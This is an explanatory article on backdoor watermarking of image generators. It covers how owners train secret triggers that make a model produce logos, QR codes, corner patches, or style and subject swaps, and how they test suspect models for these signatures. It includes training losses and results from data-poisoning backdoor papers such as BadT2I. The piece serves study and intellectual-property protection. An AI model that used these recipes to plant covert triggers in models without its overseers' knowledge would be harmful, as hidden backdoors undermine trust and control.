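# Visual patterns, styles and anomalies as backdoor signatures in image generation models

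## What is a backdoor signature, and how is it used to check where a model came from?

A backdoor signature is a visual result that the owner of an image generator trains the model to produce in response to a secret input, called a trigger. The trigger is typically a rare string of characters in a prompt. The signature may be a logo, a fixed picture, a change of style or subject, or an anomaly too faint for a person to notice. Owners plant signatures so they can later test whether someone else's model was copied or derived from theirs. Researchers usually call the technique backdoor watermarking, and *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely used way to watermark diffusion models, the family that includes most image generators.

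Suppose a company releases an image model for anyone to download, under a licence that forbids commercial use. Months later, a paid website begins selling images that look much like those the company's model produces. The operator does not disclose which model the site runs, and customers see only a prompt box and the finished pictures. The company types its secret string into the box and gets back images that carry its logo, which never appears when ordinary prompts are used on the site. An unrelated model would not be expected to respond this way, so the logo is evidence that the site runs the company's model or a descendant of it.

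The case is hypothetical, but licences of this kind exist. Black Forest Labs, an image-generation start-up, permits only non-commercial use of its FLUX.1 dev model, and the same limits apply to every derivative. Under its *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, paying licensees must report data such as the number of images they generate, or run tracking software if the company requires it. An owner with such terms has reason to look for services that run the model without a licence. The logo also has a precedent in *“Lazy” Layers to Make Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models More Traceable* (2024), which opens with a diffusion model that inserts the letters "DIFF" into its images when it receives a trigger.

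### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

Most published work on signatures concerns latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, which Stable Diffusion follows. Such a model works mostly on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent image. An image encoder compresses the picture, and an image decoder expands it again. With a reduction factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, each holding a few numbers. A text encoder separately turns the prompt into vectors. Another network, the denoiser, removes noise from the latent image step by step. It takes in the prompt through cross-attention, which weighs the prompt's vectors for each part of the latent image.

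Training starts from a picture and its caption y. The encoder produces the latent image z_0, and the training program picks a random step t and a sample of random noise ε, and mixes the two:

z_t = √a_t · z_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows, so that later steps contain more noise and less picture. The denoiser, with weights θ, receives the mixture z_t, the step t and the encoded caption τ(y), and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared error of that estimate, the noise-prediction loss:

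L(θ) = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖² ]

To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise in the latent space. Guided by the prompt, it removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, then passes the final result to the image decoder.

The training loss doesn't measure whether a caption matches its image. If an owner pairs a nonsense word with a logo, the same loss trains the denoiser to move from noise towards the logo whenever the word appears. Because generation starts from random noise, the same prompt gives a different image each time.

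Newer models use a different design. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, which the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry dates to November 2025, is a "rectified flow transformer" with 32 billion parameters. It uses a transformer in place of the older U-Net denoising network, and it learns the direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself. Most published tests of signatures used Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 2022 model, so their results do not establish how the same signature would behave in a model like FLUX.2.

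### Fine-tuning and LoRA

People who download a model often adapt it before they use it. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on new data, for example to teach it a drawing style or a person's face. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. A cheaper and very common method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed for language models. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W_0 as it is and learns a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

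W = W_0 + BA

If W_0 has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a correction of rank 10 needs 20,000 numbers instead of a million. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. The user can keep the correction in a small separate file or add it to the weights, in which case the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

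An owner should expect a suspect model to differ from the one that was released. *SleeperMark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) assumes an adversary who obtains an unauthorised copy, fine-tunes it for a new task and sells access to the result. The adaptations it considers include LoRA for a new style, training on a particular subject, and extra layers that let users steer the image with inputs other than text. The owner wants to know whether the suspect model descends from the original, even if the two are no longer identical.

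### From classifiers to image generators

A backdoor is a link, learned in training, between a trigger and an unusual output, and it barely changes how the model responds to other inputs. Security researchers first studied backdoors as an attack, since someone who tampers with a model's training can make it misbehave on command. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) instead used backdoors to benefit the model's owner. *R-CoT* (2026), a paper on watermarks for language models, credits that work with introducing backdoor-based watermarking.

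Their models were classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. They define a backdoor as a set of trigger inputs with a wrong label for each. A model carries the backdoor if it rarely mislabels ordinary inputs and rarely fails to give trigger inputs their planted labels, with the same small bound on both error rates. They took 100 abstract images, gave each a random label ("automobile", in one case) and trained on them alongside the normal data. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the marked classifiers gave the planted label for all 100 images. An unmarked classifier did so for 7%, about what random guessing would give. Both marked and unmarked classifiers labeled between 93.4% and 93.9% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

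Adi and colleagues also guarded against owners who cheat by choosing the triggers after seeing the suspect model. They used a commitment, a dated cryptographic record that fixes a secret trigger and signature without revealing them. The owner publishes the commitment before any dispute and opens it later to prove the claim.

This scheme relies on a classifier always giving the same picture the same label, which either matches the planted one or does not. A diffusion model draws fresh noise for each image and can return any picture. *Fingerprinting Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2025) gives this difference as the reason existing ownership tests are hard to adapt to diffusion models. The owner of an image generator therefore has to request several images and decide how closely an image must resemble the signature to count as a match, and how many matches are enough.

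Some image signatures are harder to match by chance than a classifier's label. An unrelated classifier choosing among ten labels will quite often give the expected one by luck. In *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion to respond to the prompt "[V]" with a scannable QR code, and it is hard to see how an unrelated model would produce the same code. A shift in style or a faint anomaly could more easily appear by chance, so checking for one relies more on statistics.

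### The general scheme

Methods differ in what they plant and in how they train it, but most of them follow the sequence that Qi and colleagues set out in general form:

1. Choose a trigger and a signature. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarking Diffusion Model*, recommend a meaningless word such as "ikun", because a common word would spoil the images of everyone who used it innocently. The owner also fixes how the trigger enters a prompt, for instance always at the start.
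2. Train them in. The owner fine-tunes the model on triggered prompts paired with the signature. Training on these pairs alone would damage the rest of the model, so the owner also mixes in ordinary prompts and images, or penalises departures from a frozen copy, an unchanged copy of the original model that serves as a reference.
3. Query the suspect. The owner sends a number of triggered prompts, N, and collects N images, each from its own random noise.
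4. Apply a decision rule. The rule takes the N images and returns yes or no. It may compare each image with a stored target or decode a string of bits from it, with a threshold that the owner has set in advance on models that never carried the signature.

A black-box check consists only of sending inputs to the suspect model and looking at the images it produces. A white-box check needs the model's weights, and can look for evidence in the weights or in the network's internal activity. Zhao and colleagues point out that commercial applications typically offer only a black-box interface, which is the main reason for using a trigger. White-box access is still possible in some disputes. Qi and colleagues, for example, describe a setting in which a trusted authority obtains a copy of the suspect model.

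A black-box check also depends on the operator passing the prompt to the model unaltered and returning the image that the model produced. Qi and colleagues observe that existing methods often assume such "faithful" responses without saying so, although an operator who expects a test has good reason to interfere. A missing signature therefore does not rule out that the model came from the suspected source.

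### Triggered signatures and marks on every image

Another way to mark a generator is to have it hide a message in every image it produces. Zhao and colleagues did this for smaller models without text prompts by hiding a string of bits in all the training pictures, so that every generated image carried it. For Stable Diffusion, they used the triggered QR code instead.

The choice between marking every output and using a triggered signature depends on what the owner needs to find out. If every output carries a mark, someone who finds a picture online can run a decoder on it to learn whether a given model made it, without querying the model. A triggered signature cannot identify the source of such a picture, because the person who made it will not have typed the trigger. It is used to establish where a model came from, and the owner must be able to query the model to check for it.

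The two approaches overlap in practice. If every image from a suspect service carries the owner's bits, that is also evidence about the model behind it. Wang and colleagues combine the two by hiding a message in the image only when the trigger is present. Checking a stolen model, though, requires a mark in the weights. Some systems instead add a mark by adjusting the initial noise, but Wang and colleagues note that this fails once an adversary has the whole model, because the adversary can leave the adjustment out.

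### What an owner wants from a signature

Different papers use different names, but the wanted properties are much the same:

- The signature should be harmless to normal use, so that prompts without the trigger give images as good as before.
- It should be rare elsewhere, meaning that models without the backdoor do not produce it when they receive the trigger.
- It should be durable under later changes to the model, above all under fine-tuning, the threat on which Xie, Min and colleagues (2025) concentrate in *RoMa*.
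- It should be hard to find, both for someone who inspects the model and for someone who watches the prompts and images that pass through a service.
- It should be hard to forge, so that an outsider cannot present a trigger of their own as proof of owning somebody else's model.

An owner cannot maximise all of these at once. For instance, Adi and colleagues warn that a larger set of triggers makes a chance match less likely but lowers the classifier's accuracy.

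Two measures recur in tests of these properties. Researchers gauge harm to normal use mainly with FID, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a set of generated images with a set of reference images, usually real photographs. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and the measure then compares the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the features in the two sets:

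FID = ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² + Tr(Σ_1 + Σ_2 − 2(Σ_1Σ_2)^½)

A lower score is better. Scores vary with the reference set and the number of images, so those from different papers can rarely be compared directly. The useful figure is the difference between the unmarked and marked models' scores in the same test. Because this difference summarizes thousands of images, it can still miss damage to a handful of prompts.

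SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. It works well for checking whether a triggered image reproduces a fixed target, but it is a poor guide to quality when the images merely share a subject, because two good pictures of a dog on a beach can have the dog in different places. Liu and colleagues generated 5,000 images from the captions of real photographs, and their unmarked model averaged an SSIM of only 0.11 against those photographs.

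## How can a trigger make a generator draw a fixed pattern?

A fixed pattern is the most direct kind of signature, because the owner can compare the suspect model's images with a stored copy. Training is harder, because the generator has to draw the same pattern from any starting noise when it receives the trigger, and normal pictures otherwise. An early solution was developed for generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. It combined an input that never occurs in ordinary use with an extra term in the training loss. Later designs for diffusion models use variations on both.

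### A logo in the output of a GAN

A GAN has two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into an image in a single pass. The discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones, and the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real.

Ong, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks*, trained three GANs to add a logo to their images. One of them, DCGAN, makes small pictures from a latent vector z of 128 numbers, each of which comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To make a trigger, the owner overwrites n of these numbers with a constant c:

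f(z) = z ⊙ b + c(1 − b)

The mask b is a list of 128 ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The random number stays wherever b is 1, and the constant replaces it wherever b is 0. With n = 5 and c = −10, five entries lie ten standard deviations below the mean, a value that random sampling will in practice never produce. The other 123 entries stay random, so the owner can use one secret mask and constant to make as many different triggers as are needed for a test.

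For the training target, the program takes the image that the generator makes from the unaltered z and pastes the logo onto it. If g stands for the pasting step, the extra loss is

L_w = 1 − SSIM(G(f(z)), g(G(z)))

and the generator's total loss is

L = L_GAN + λ · L_w

where L_GAN is the usual GAN loss and λ sets how much the logo counts. L_w falls to zero when the generator reproduces the target exactly. The logo measures 16 by 16 pixels in an image of 32 by 32, which makes it large enough to recognise.

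The other two GANs take a picture as input. SRGAN enlarges small pictures fourfold, and CycleGAN translates pictures from one kind to another, in this case street-scene label maps to photographs. For both, the trigger is a patch of random noise that the owner pastes onto the input, and the loss stays the same.

Ong and colleagues measured logo quality as the SSIM between the logo the model drew and the original. It averaged 0.97 for DCGAN, 0.93 for SRGAN and 0.90 for CycleGAN. They consider any score above 0.75 enough to make the logo unambiguous. SRGAN's scores varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so some of its logos may have scored close to 0.75. The logo did not appear to harm DCGAN's ordinary images, whose FID on CIFAR-10 was 26.54 without it and 24.83 with it. Training took about a quarter longer with the logo.

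Raising λ makes the logo more exact but eventually damages everything else the generator draws. For DCGAN, the results were:

| Loss weight λ | FID of ordinary images (lower is better) | SSIM of the logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.88 | 0.926 |
| 0.5 | 26.57 | 0.956 |
| 1.0 | 28.19 | 0.965 |
| 5.0 | 32.46 | 0.979 |
| 10.0 | 47.38 | 0.982 |

Differences of one or two points of FID mean little here, because other DCGAN runs in the same paper, apparently with the same settings as the row for λ = 1.0, gave 24.83 and 26.05. The rise at λ = 5 and 10 is too large for such variation to explain. Weights that high also bring almost no benefit, since the logo was already far above the 0.75 limit at the lowest weight. Ong and colleagues chose 1.0, but an owner who only needs a recognisable logo could use a lower weight.

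The choice of the constant matters even more. With c = 0, the FID rose to 276 and the logo's SSIM fell to 0.37, so both the ordinary pictures and the logo were poor. Zero is the most common value in an ordinary latent vector, so setting five of the 128 numbers to zero does not set a trigger apart. The generator then has to produce both ordinary pictures and the logo from nearly the same input. With c at ±5 or ±10, the FID returned to about 26.

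This design suits a black-box check only if the service accepts the trigger. SRGAN and CycleGAN take images as input, so the owner can upload one with the noise patch. A service built on DCGAN might well sample the latent vector itself, in which case the owner couldn't enter the constant.

### A whole picture in answer to a prompt

Text-to-image models solve that problem, because every user can type a prompt. WatermarkDM, the QR-code design of Zhao and colleagues, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion v1.4 on a single pair: the prompt "[V]", or c̃, and a picture of the code that fills the whole image, x̃. The loss is

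L(θ) = E[ η_t ‖x_θ(α_t x̃ + σ_t ε, c̃) − x̃‖² ] + λ‖θ − θ̂‖_1

The expectation is the ordinary diffusion loss, except that the network x_θ estimates the clean picture instead of the noise. The two estimates are equivalent because either can be calculated from the other when the noisy mixture is known. α_t and σ_t are the shares of picture and noise at step t, and η_t is the weight of that step.

Normally this loss averages over a huge collection of pictures, and the best estimate depends on the noisy input. With a single picture, the best estimate is always x̃, at every step and for every sample of noise. The trained model therefore moves towards the same QR code at each step, whatever noise it starts from, which makes the result repeatable. Using a single picture also means that the owner needs none of the original training data.

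The rest of the formula protects the model's other abilities. It adds up the absolute change in every weight since the start of fine-tuning, where θ̂ stands for the weights of the frozen copy. This sum, called the L1 norm, penalises each extra bit of change equally, however far a weight has already moved, so it favours solutions that alter few weights and leave the rest almost unchanged.

How well this works depends on λ:

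- If λ is zero, the model learns the QR code but gradually forgets how to draw anything else well. Prompts such as "An astronaut walking in the deep universe, photorealistic" yield crude pictures that only roughly match the words.
- If λ is too large, the model stays so close to the original that it never learns the code properly. Ordinary prompts work as before, but "[V]" gives a meaningless pattern that looks like a QR code and does not scan.
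- At λ = 0.001, Zhao and colleagues obtained a scannable code and kept good images for ordinary prompts.

They judged the effect on ordinary prompts mainly from sample images, so it is harder to quantify than for the GAN. Penalizing weight changes is also an indirect safeguard, because a small change in some weights can alter images more than a large change in others.

A QR code has a practical advantage over most pictures because a scanner can read text from it, such as the owner's web address, and use redundant data in the code to correct some errors. The owner can check whether the text is right instead of arguing about how similar two images are. Zhao and colleagues also planted a photograph of a woman that engineers have long used as a test image, a photograph of a toy, and a picture of the word "WatermarkDM". Fine-tuning took 15 minutes on four graphics processors, which is fast enough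 to give every licensee a copy with a different code. The owner could then use the code as a serial number to identify which copy leaked.

### A patch in the corner of a normal picture

A whole-image signature replaces whatever the rest of the prompt describes. A backdoor can instead change only a small area of the picture. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) developed such a method, Pixel-Backdoor, as one of the three BadT2I attacks in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*. They present it mainly as a threat, but note that owners could use the same technique to mark their models.

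The signature is a patch of 128 by 128 pixels in the upper left corner. In a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the size at which Stable Diffusion v1.4 normally works, that is a sixteenth of the area. To prepare a training example, the program takes an ordinary captioned photograph, pastes the patch into the corner and adds the trigger to the caption. The loss that teaches the backdoor is the usual noise-prediction loss on these altered examples:

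L_Bkd = E[ ‖ε_θ(z_p,t, t, c_tr) − ε‖² ]

Here z_p,t is the noisy latent of the photograph with the patch, and c_tr is the encoded caption with the trigger. The scenes and captions vary across examples, but the patch and the trigger always appear together. The denoiser therefore learns to associate the trigger with the patch, while the caption still determines the rest of the picture.

A regularisation loss keeps ordinary prompts working:

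L_Reg = E[ ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε̂(z_t, t, c)‖² ]

Here z_t comes from an unaltered photograph and c from its unaltered caption. The frozen copy and the model in training both estimate the noise, and the loss measures how far apart their estimates are. Zhao and colleagues compare the two models' weights, whereas this loss compares what the models do. The weights can change freely as long as the response to a normal caption stays the same. The total loss is a weighted average of the two:

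L = λ · L_Bkd + (1 − λ) · L_Reg

with λ = 0.5 in the main experiments.

Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 for 2,000 steps of 16 images each, which took less than two hours on four graphics processors. They tried three patches and trained a classifier to detect whether a generated image contained the patch. The activation rate was 98.8% for the letter M, 97.8% for a detailed landscape, and 88.5% for a smiling face in simple lines. The FID on ordinary captions rose from 12.97 for the original model to 13.44 with the letter, 13.00 with the landscape, and 13.30 with the face. The landscape was the most detailed patch but raised the FID least, so a detailed signature does not necessarily harm ordinary outputs more than a simple one.

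An activation rate below 100% is not a serious problem for an owner who can request several images. If each image independently has an 88.5% chance of showing the face, the chance that none of five images shows it is about 1 in 50,000.

Two further experiments support the design. In one, Zhai and colleagues drew attention maps, which show the parts of an image that a given word influences most. The trigger's influence was concentrated on the corner with the patch, as one would expect if the model had learned to link the trigger to that area. In the other, they removed the regularisation loss, which compares the model with a frozen copy, and mixed altered examples into normal training data instead. Over a range of mixing ratios, this produced worse ordinary images and less exact patches than the full method.

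The patch reached about its best accuracy after 2,000 training steps, and continuing well beyond that slightly lowered the quality of ordinary images. Changes of subject or style took 8,000 steps and still reached lower activation rates, which suggests that a fixed patch is easier for this model to learn.

A service that crops its images could also cut off a patch without knowing it was there, because the patch always sits in the same corner. A whole-image signature doesn't have this weakness.

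### Triggers that do not go into the prompt

Some diffusion models take no prompt at all and draw random examples of whatever they learned, such as faces. For these, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Diffusion Models via the Watermark Diffusion Process*, put the trigger into the noisy image itself. Their trigger is a second picture, b, such as a copyright symbol or a random black-and-white pattern that the owner generates from a secret key. At every step of the process, the program mixes b into the noisy image:

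x̃_t = γ_1 x_t + (1 − γ_1) b

The factor γ_1 lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value gives the trigger more influence. Peng and colleagues prove that the mixed images form a diffusion process of their own, with an average that b has shifted and with noise that γ_1 has scaled down. The same kind of noise-prediction loss therefore works for it, and one network can learn both processes together:

L = E[ γ_2 ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² + ‖ε_w − ε_θ(x̃_t^w, t)‖² ]

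The part with weight γ_2 trains the network as usual on normal pictures. The other part trains it on the signature, for example an icon of an apple, with b mixed in and its own noise ε_w. Like the constant −10 in the GAN, the picture b moves the input far enough from the model's normal inputs that the two tasks do not interfere.

To extract the signature, the owner starts from random noise and generates an image in the usual number of steps. Before each step, the owner mixes b into a copy of the current image and gives that copy to the network. The network estimates the noise, and the owner removes it from the current image rather than the copy. If the model carries the signature, the apple appears at the end.

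The extracted icon matched the original very closely, with an SSIM of 0.997 or 0.998 on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Models given the same amount of fine-tuning without the signature scored 0.029 and 0.001. The average FID of ordinary images rose from 5.49 to 5.74 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.94 to 2.05 on CelebA. This is a white-box check, because the owner must control every step of generation, which a prompt box does not allow. It is useful once a court or another third party has obtained the suspect model, but it helps little in finding out which service to suspect.

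*Dynamic Watermarks in Images Generated by Diffusion Models* (Chen, Vice and colleagues, 2025) moved this method into the latent space of Stable Diffusion and used a QR code as the signature. The code records who fine-tuned the model, the machine's network address and the time. In the paper's example, extraction slightly deformed the logo in the middle of the code, but the code still scanned correctly. The secret key enters during generation, not through the prompt, so the owner needs the same deep access as before. This is less convenient than WatermarkDM's typed trigger, but there is no trigger that an ordinary user could type by accident.

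Image-editing models can be checked with black-box access even when the trigger is not in the prompt, because the user also uploads a picture. The user marks an area of the picture and describes what should fill it. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Li, Ma and Cheng, 2024) hides the trigger in the uploaded picture as a change too slight to see. A small network calculates a different change for each picture, with a fixed limit on the change to any pixel. Training alternates between this network, which learns to make changes that trigger the signature, and the diffusion model, which learns to produce the signature in response and to edit clean pictures normally.

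The signature was a picture of a hat, which the marked model returned whatever the text instruction was. Li and colleagues found that the mean squared error between the output and the original picture averaged 0.026 for the marked model and 0.452 for an unmarked one, and 50 queries were enough to show the difference. They suggest a threshold of 0.1 to separate the two. Because the text has no effect, rewriting or filtering prompts would not stop this test. However, the experiment used images of 64 by 64 pixels, far smaller than the pictures people upload to a commercial service.

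### Which words make a good trigger?

Most owners of text-to-image models will put the trigger in the prompt, so they mainly need to choose which words to use. Zhao and colleagues took their trigger, "[V]", from DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model what a particular person or object looks like. Fine-tuning can make a word lose its old meaning, a problem called language drift. To avoid this, DreamBooth uses a rare identifier, which has hardly any old meaning to lose.

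Qi and colleagues describe rare tokens and other artificial patterns as the most common triggers, though such strings are easier for an outsider to notice. Zhai and colleagues use the zero-width space as their standard trigger to make it less conspicuous. People cannot see this character, but the text encoder still processes it. However, a service that strips invisible characters from its prompts would remove the trigger.

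A newer design uses a small private vocabulary instead of one string. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) defines 16 watermark words and one trigger word, and the words in the prompt determine which message the model hides in the image. A trigger can therefore carry information as well as switch a signature on, although the signature here is a hidden pattern rather than a visible picture.

#### When ordinary words set off the signature

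Adding common words to a rare trigger can make ordinary prompts produce the planted picture. Zhao and colleagues trained one model with "[V]" and another with "A photo of [V]". Both drew the planted picture when they received their exact trigger. In the first model, "[V]" had no visible effect inside a longer, ordinary sentence. The second model also drew the planted picture for normal prompts that contained "a photo of", regardless of their other words. Many prompts start with that phrase, so this would ruin the model for ordinary use.

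This happens because the training data doesn't show that only the complete phrase should produce the QR code. When the model trains on "A photo of [V]" paired with the code, it can lower its training loss by connecting the code with any of the words in the phrase.

Zhai and colleagues met the same problem when they deliberately chose a trigger of everyday words, "I love diffusion". After simple training on altered examples, the patch also appeared for prompts that contained only some of those words. They solved this by changing the captions in the regularisation loss, in two ways, each applied half the time:

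1. They put some of the trigger's words, but never the whole trigger, at the front of an ordinary caption.
2. They inserted the complete trigger somewhere other than at the front.

In both cases, the model being trained had to match the noise estimate of the frozen copy, which had not been trained to produce the patch. Training therefore included examples of what should not trigger the patch. Afterwards, the patch appeared only when the full phrase came at the start of the prompt.

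This shows that an owner can use common words as a trigger, as long as training includes near misses. The examples cover only fragments and wrong positions, so other variations, such as a paraphrase or a translation, might still produce the pattern. A person could also type a trigger sentence of everyday words by chance, which is very unlikely with a meaningless string.

#### Tying the trigger to a position

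Liu and colleagues made position part of the secret from the start. They worked with an early latent diffusion model that uses BERT, a language model, as its text encoder. The signature was a picture of a figure with a chicken's face, overalls and a basketball, and the trigger was "ikun". They compared two methods:

- In NaiveWM, the trigger goes after a randomly chosen word of the caption, so the model learns to respond to it anywhere.
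- In FixedWM, the trigger works only in one place, by default after the second word.

For NaiveWM, 10% of the training captions carried the trigger and the rest were normal. With a share between 5% and 20%, the FID of ordinary images stayed below 29.5, compared with 28.3 for the unmarked model. It rose to 62 at 50% and to 263 at 100%. At 100%, every image contained the planted picture, with or without the trigger, because the training data included no normal examples.

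Liu and colleagues first trained FixedWM on captions with the trigger in the right place and captions without it, but the trigger's position had no effect. They then added captions with the trigger in the wrong place, paired with the normal image, and the model learned the difference. Zhai and colleagues used the same remedy for "I love diffusion".

The restriction reduced image quality. On prompts without the trigger, the FID was 29.5 for NaiveWM and 31.7 for FixedWM, and it was 32.5 for FixedWM when the trigger was in the wrong place. Neither method copied the picture very exactly. The mean squared error against the original was 0.118 for NaiveWM and 0.121 for FixedWM, while the corresponding unmarked models scored 0.208 and 0.236. That gap is much narrower than in the editing experiment of Li and colleagues. A person would tell marked from unmarked outputs more easily, since the chicken's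 face and the basketball are recognisable even when the pixels do not line up.

The length of the trigger also matters. A text encoder splits unfamiliar words into several pieces, called tokens, and Liu and colleagues tried triggers of one to five tokens, from "chicken" to "[i-kun]". With NaiveWM, longer triggers gave a more accurate signature but made ordinary images slightly worse, raising the FID from 28.7 to 31.1. With FixedWM, the three-token trigger largely failed, and the team found little trace of the planted picture in the 100 images they checked. They conclude that longer triggers are harder to combine with a fixed position.

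The common word "chicken" gave the best FID of the five, although the same paper advises against common words. The score is probably good because few of the test captions mention chickens. A user who asked for a picture of a chicken could still get the planted figure, and the score would hardly change. To check whether a trigger is harmless, an owner should therefore measure FID and also test prompts that contain the trigger's words, its fragments or similar words.

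A fixed position makes accidental activation less likely, and an outsider who learns the secret word must also find out where it goes. But it also makes the owner's test less reliable, because some services add their own text to a user's prompt, for example to set a style. Two extra words at the front would move "ikun" from third place to fifth, and a stolen model would then return an ordinary picture.

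## How can a trigger change the style or subject of an image?

A trigger can also change the style or subject of an image without adding a fixed picture. The prompt "A dog runs across the field" plus the trigger might produce an oil painting of the dog, or a photograph of a cat instead. Zhai and colleagues built both kinds of signature alongside their corner patch, and called them Style-Backdoor and Object-Backdoor. Stable Diffusion can already draw oil paintings and cats when a user asks for them, so training only has to connect the trigger to an existing ability.

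### Training a style into the model

Style-Backdoor needs ordinary captioned pictures and a frozen copy of the model. One training step goes as follows:

1. The program takes a captioned picture, compresses it and adds noise, which gives the noisy latent z_t.
2. It prepares two versions of the caption. One contains the trigger, and the other has the words "oil painting" added at the end.
3. The model in training receives z_t with the triggered caption. The frozen copy receives the same z_t with the "oil painting" caption. Both estimate the noise.
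4. The program adjusts the weights of the model in training to bring its estimate closer to that of the frozen copy.

The loss is the average squared difference between the two estimates:

L_Sty = E[ ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_tr) − ε̂(z_t, t, c_style)‖² ]

Here c_tr is the encoded caption with the trigger, c_style is the encoded caption with the style words, and ε̂ is the frozen copy. As with the patch, Zhai and colleagues add the regularisation loss for ordinary captions and give the two losses equal weight.

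If the two estimates matched exactly at every step of generation and both models started from the same noise, the trained model with the trigger would draw the same picture as the original model with "oil painting" in the prompt. The dog and the field stay in the picture because they are still in the triggered caption.

The owner doesn't have to collect any oil paintings. The usual noise-prediction loss would require them, because it trains the model to draw pictures like the ones in the training set. In Style-Backdoor, the training picture only provides a noisy input, and the model learns to match the frozen copy's estimate for that input. Zhai and colleagues could therefore train on a general collection of captioned images from the web.

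This method only works for signature styles that the frozen copy can already draw from a description, so an owner who wanted an original house style would still need example pictures. The result is also no different from what any user gets by typing "oil painting", so only the link between the trigger and the style is secret.

### Replacing a dog with a cat

For Object-Backdoor, Zhai and colleagues selected 250 captioned pictures of dogs and 250 of cats. They could have edited the dog pictures to show cats, but it was easier to edit the captions of the cat pictures. "A cat sits in an umbrella", for example, becomes "A dog sits in an umbrella" with the trigger in front. The model in training receives the noisy cat picture with this altered caption, and the frozen copy receives the same picture with the true one:

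L_Obj = E[ ‖ε_θ(z_b,t, t, c_b→a,tr) − ε̂(z_b,t, t, c_b)‖² ]

The letter b stands for the cat and a for the dog. z_b,t is the noisy latent of a cat picture, c_b is its true caption, and c_b→a,tr is that caption with "dog" in place of "cat" and the trigger added. The model learns to generate a cat when given a prompt for a dog that contains the trigger.

The regularisation loss uses the dog pictures with their captions unchanged. Without it, the model might learn that "dog" means a cat even when the trigger is absent. The frozen copy is also meant to prevent overfitting, which is a risk with only 250 pictures. Zhai and colleagues had the model learn from the copy's estimates instead of directly from the pictures.

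The model also drew a kitten when a triggered prompt asked for a "puppy", a word that the training captions did not contain. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the backdoor works on meaning rather than swapping one word for another. They present this as an example without an activation rate, so it is unclear how regularly it happens. If it is regular, an owner could vary the wording of test prompts and still get the signature.

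### Results on Stable Diffusion v1.4

Zhai and colleagues trained each signature into Stable Diffusion v1.4 for 8,000 steps of 16 images. The unmarked model had an FID of 12.97.

| Signature | Activation rate | FID of ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white photo | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Watercolour painting | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Oil painting | 64.9% | 13.16 |
| Dog becomes cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
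| Motorbike becomes bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |

None of the five measurably harmed ordinary images, but they were much less reliable than the patches, which appeared in 88.5% to 98.8% of triggered images. The team continued training to 16,000 steps, but the effect levelled off at around 8,000.

These activation rates depend on the classifiers used to measure them. For each style, Zhai and colleagues generated 10,000 images with the unmarked model, from captions with and without the style words, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Its accuracy was above 95%. For the subjects, they trained a classifier on real photographs, and its accuracy was just over 90%. Errors of that size could change a rate by several percentage points. The unmarked model may also not produce a convincing watercolour every time it is asked for one, in which case even perfect backdoor training would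 not give a 100% activation rate.

The attention maps match how each signature was trained. For the triggered prompt "A dog runs across the field", the patch's trigger mainly influenced the corner where the patch appears. The trigger that changes a dog to a cat concentrated on the features that distinguish the two animals, such as the nose, whiskers and ears. The trigger for the black and white photo influenced the whole image. The maps cover only one prompt per signature, but they suggest that a style, unlike a corner patch, would survive cropping.

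One model can also carry several signatures. Zhai and colleagues trained a landscape patch (trigger "alz"), the change from dog to cat ("zshq") and the black and white style ("sks") into the same model. The activation rates were 98.1%, 61.8% and 72.9% respectively, close to those of the separate models, and the FID was 13.49. An owner could use several signatures to compensate for a weak one, because an unrelated model is much less likely to respond correctly to three different triggers than to one.

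### Is a style useful as a signature?

A backdoor that changes an image's style is harder to notice than one that produces a fixed picture. Someone monitoring a service's images would soon spot a QR code or the same picture appearing repeatedly, but an oil painting of what the customer requested would look like the result of an ordinary request. A customer who set off the trigger by accident would still get the right scene, though not in the expected style.

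Because a style is less conspicuous, it is also weaker evidence of a backdoor. Anyone can check a QR code by scanning it, but deciding whether an image is a watercolour takes some judgement. The model's owner needs a classifier and has to show how often it is wrong. A classifier that is right 95% of the time may mistake a few ordinary pictures in every hundred for watercolours, so one positive result is not strong evidence.

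A model can also produce a style without any trigger. For example, an unrelated model fine-tuned on watercolours would produce watercolours for every prompt, including the owner's test prompts. The owner should therefore send each prompt with and without the trigger and compare the two sets of images. The number of images needed depends on how common the style is in the suspect model's ordinary output.

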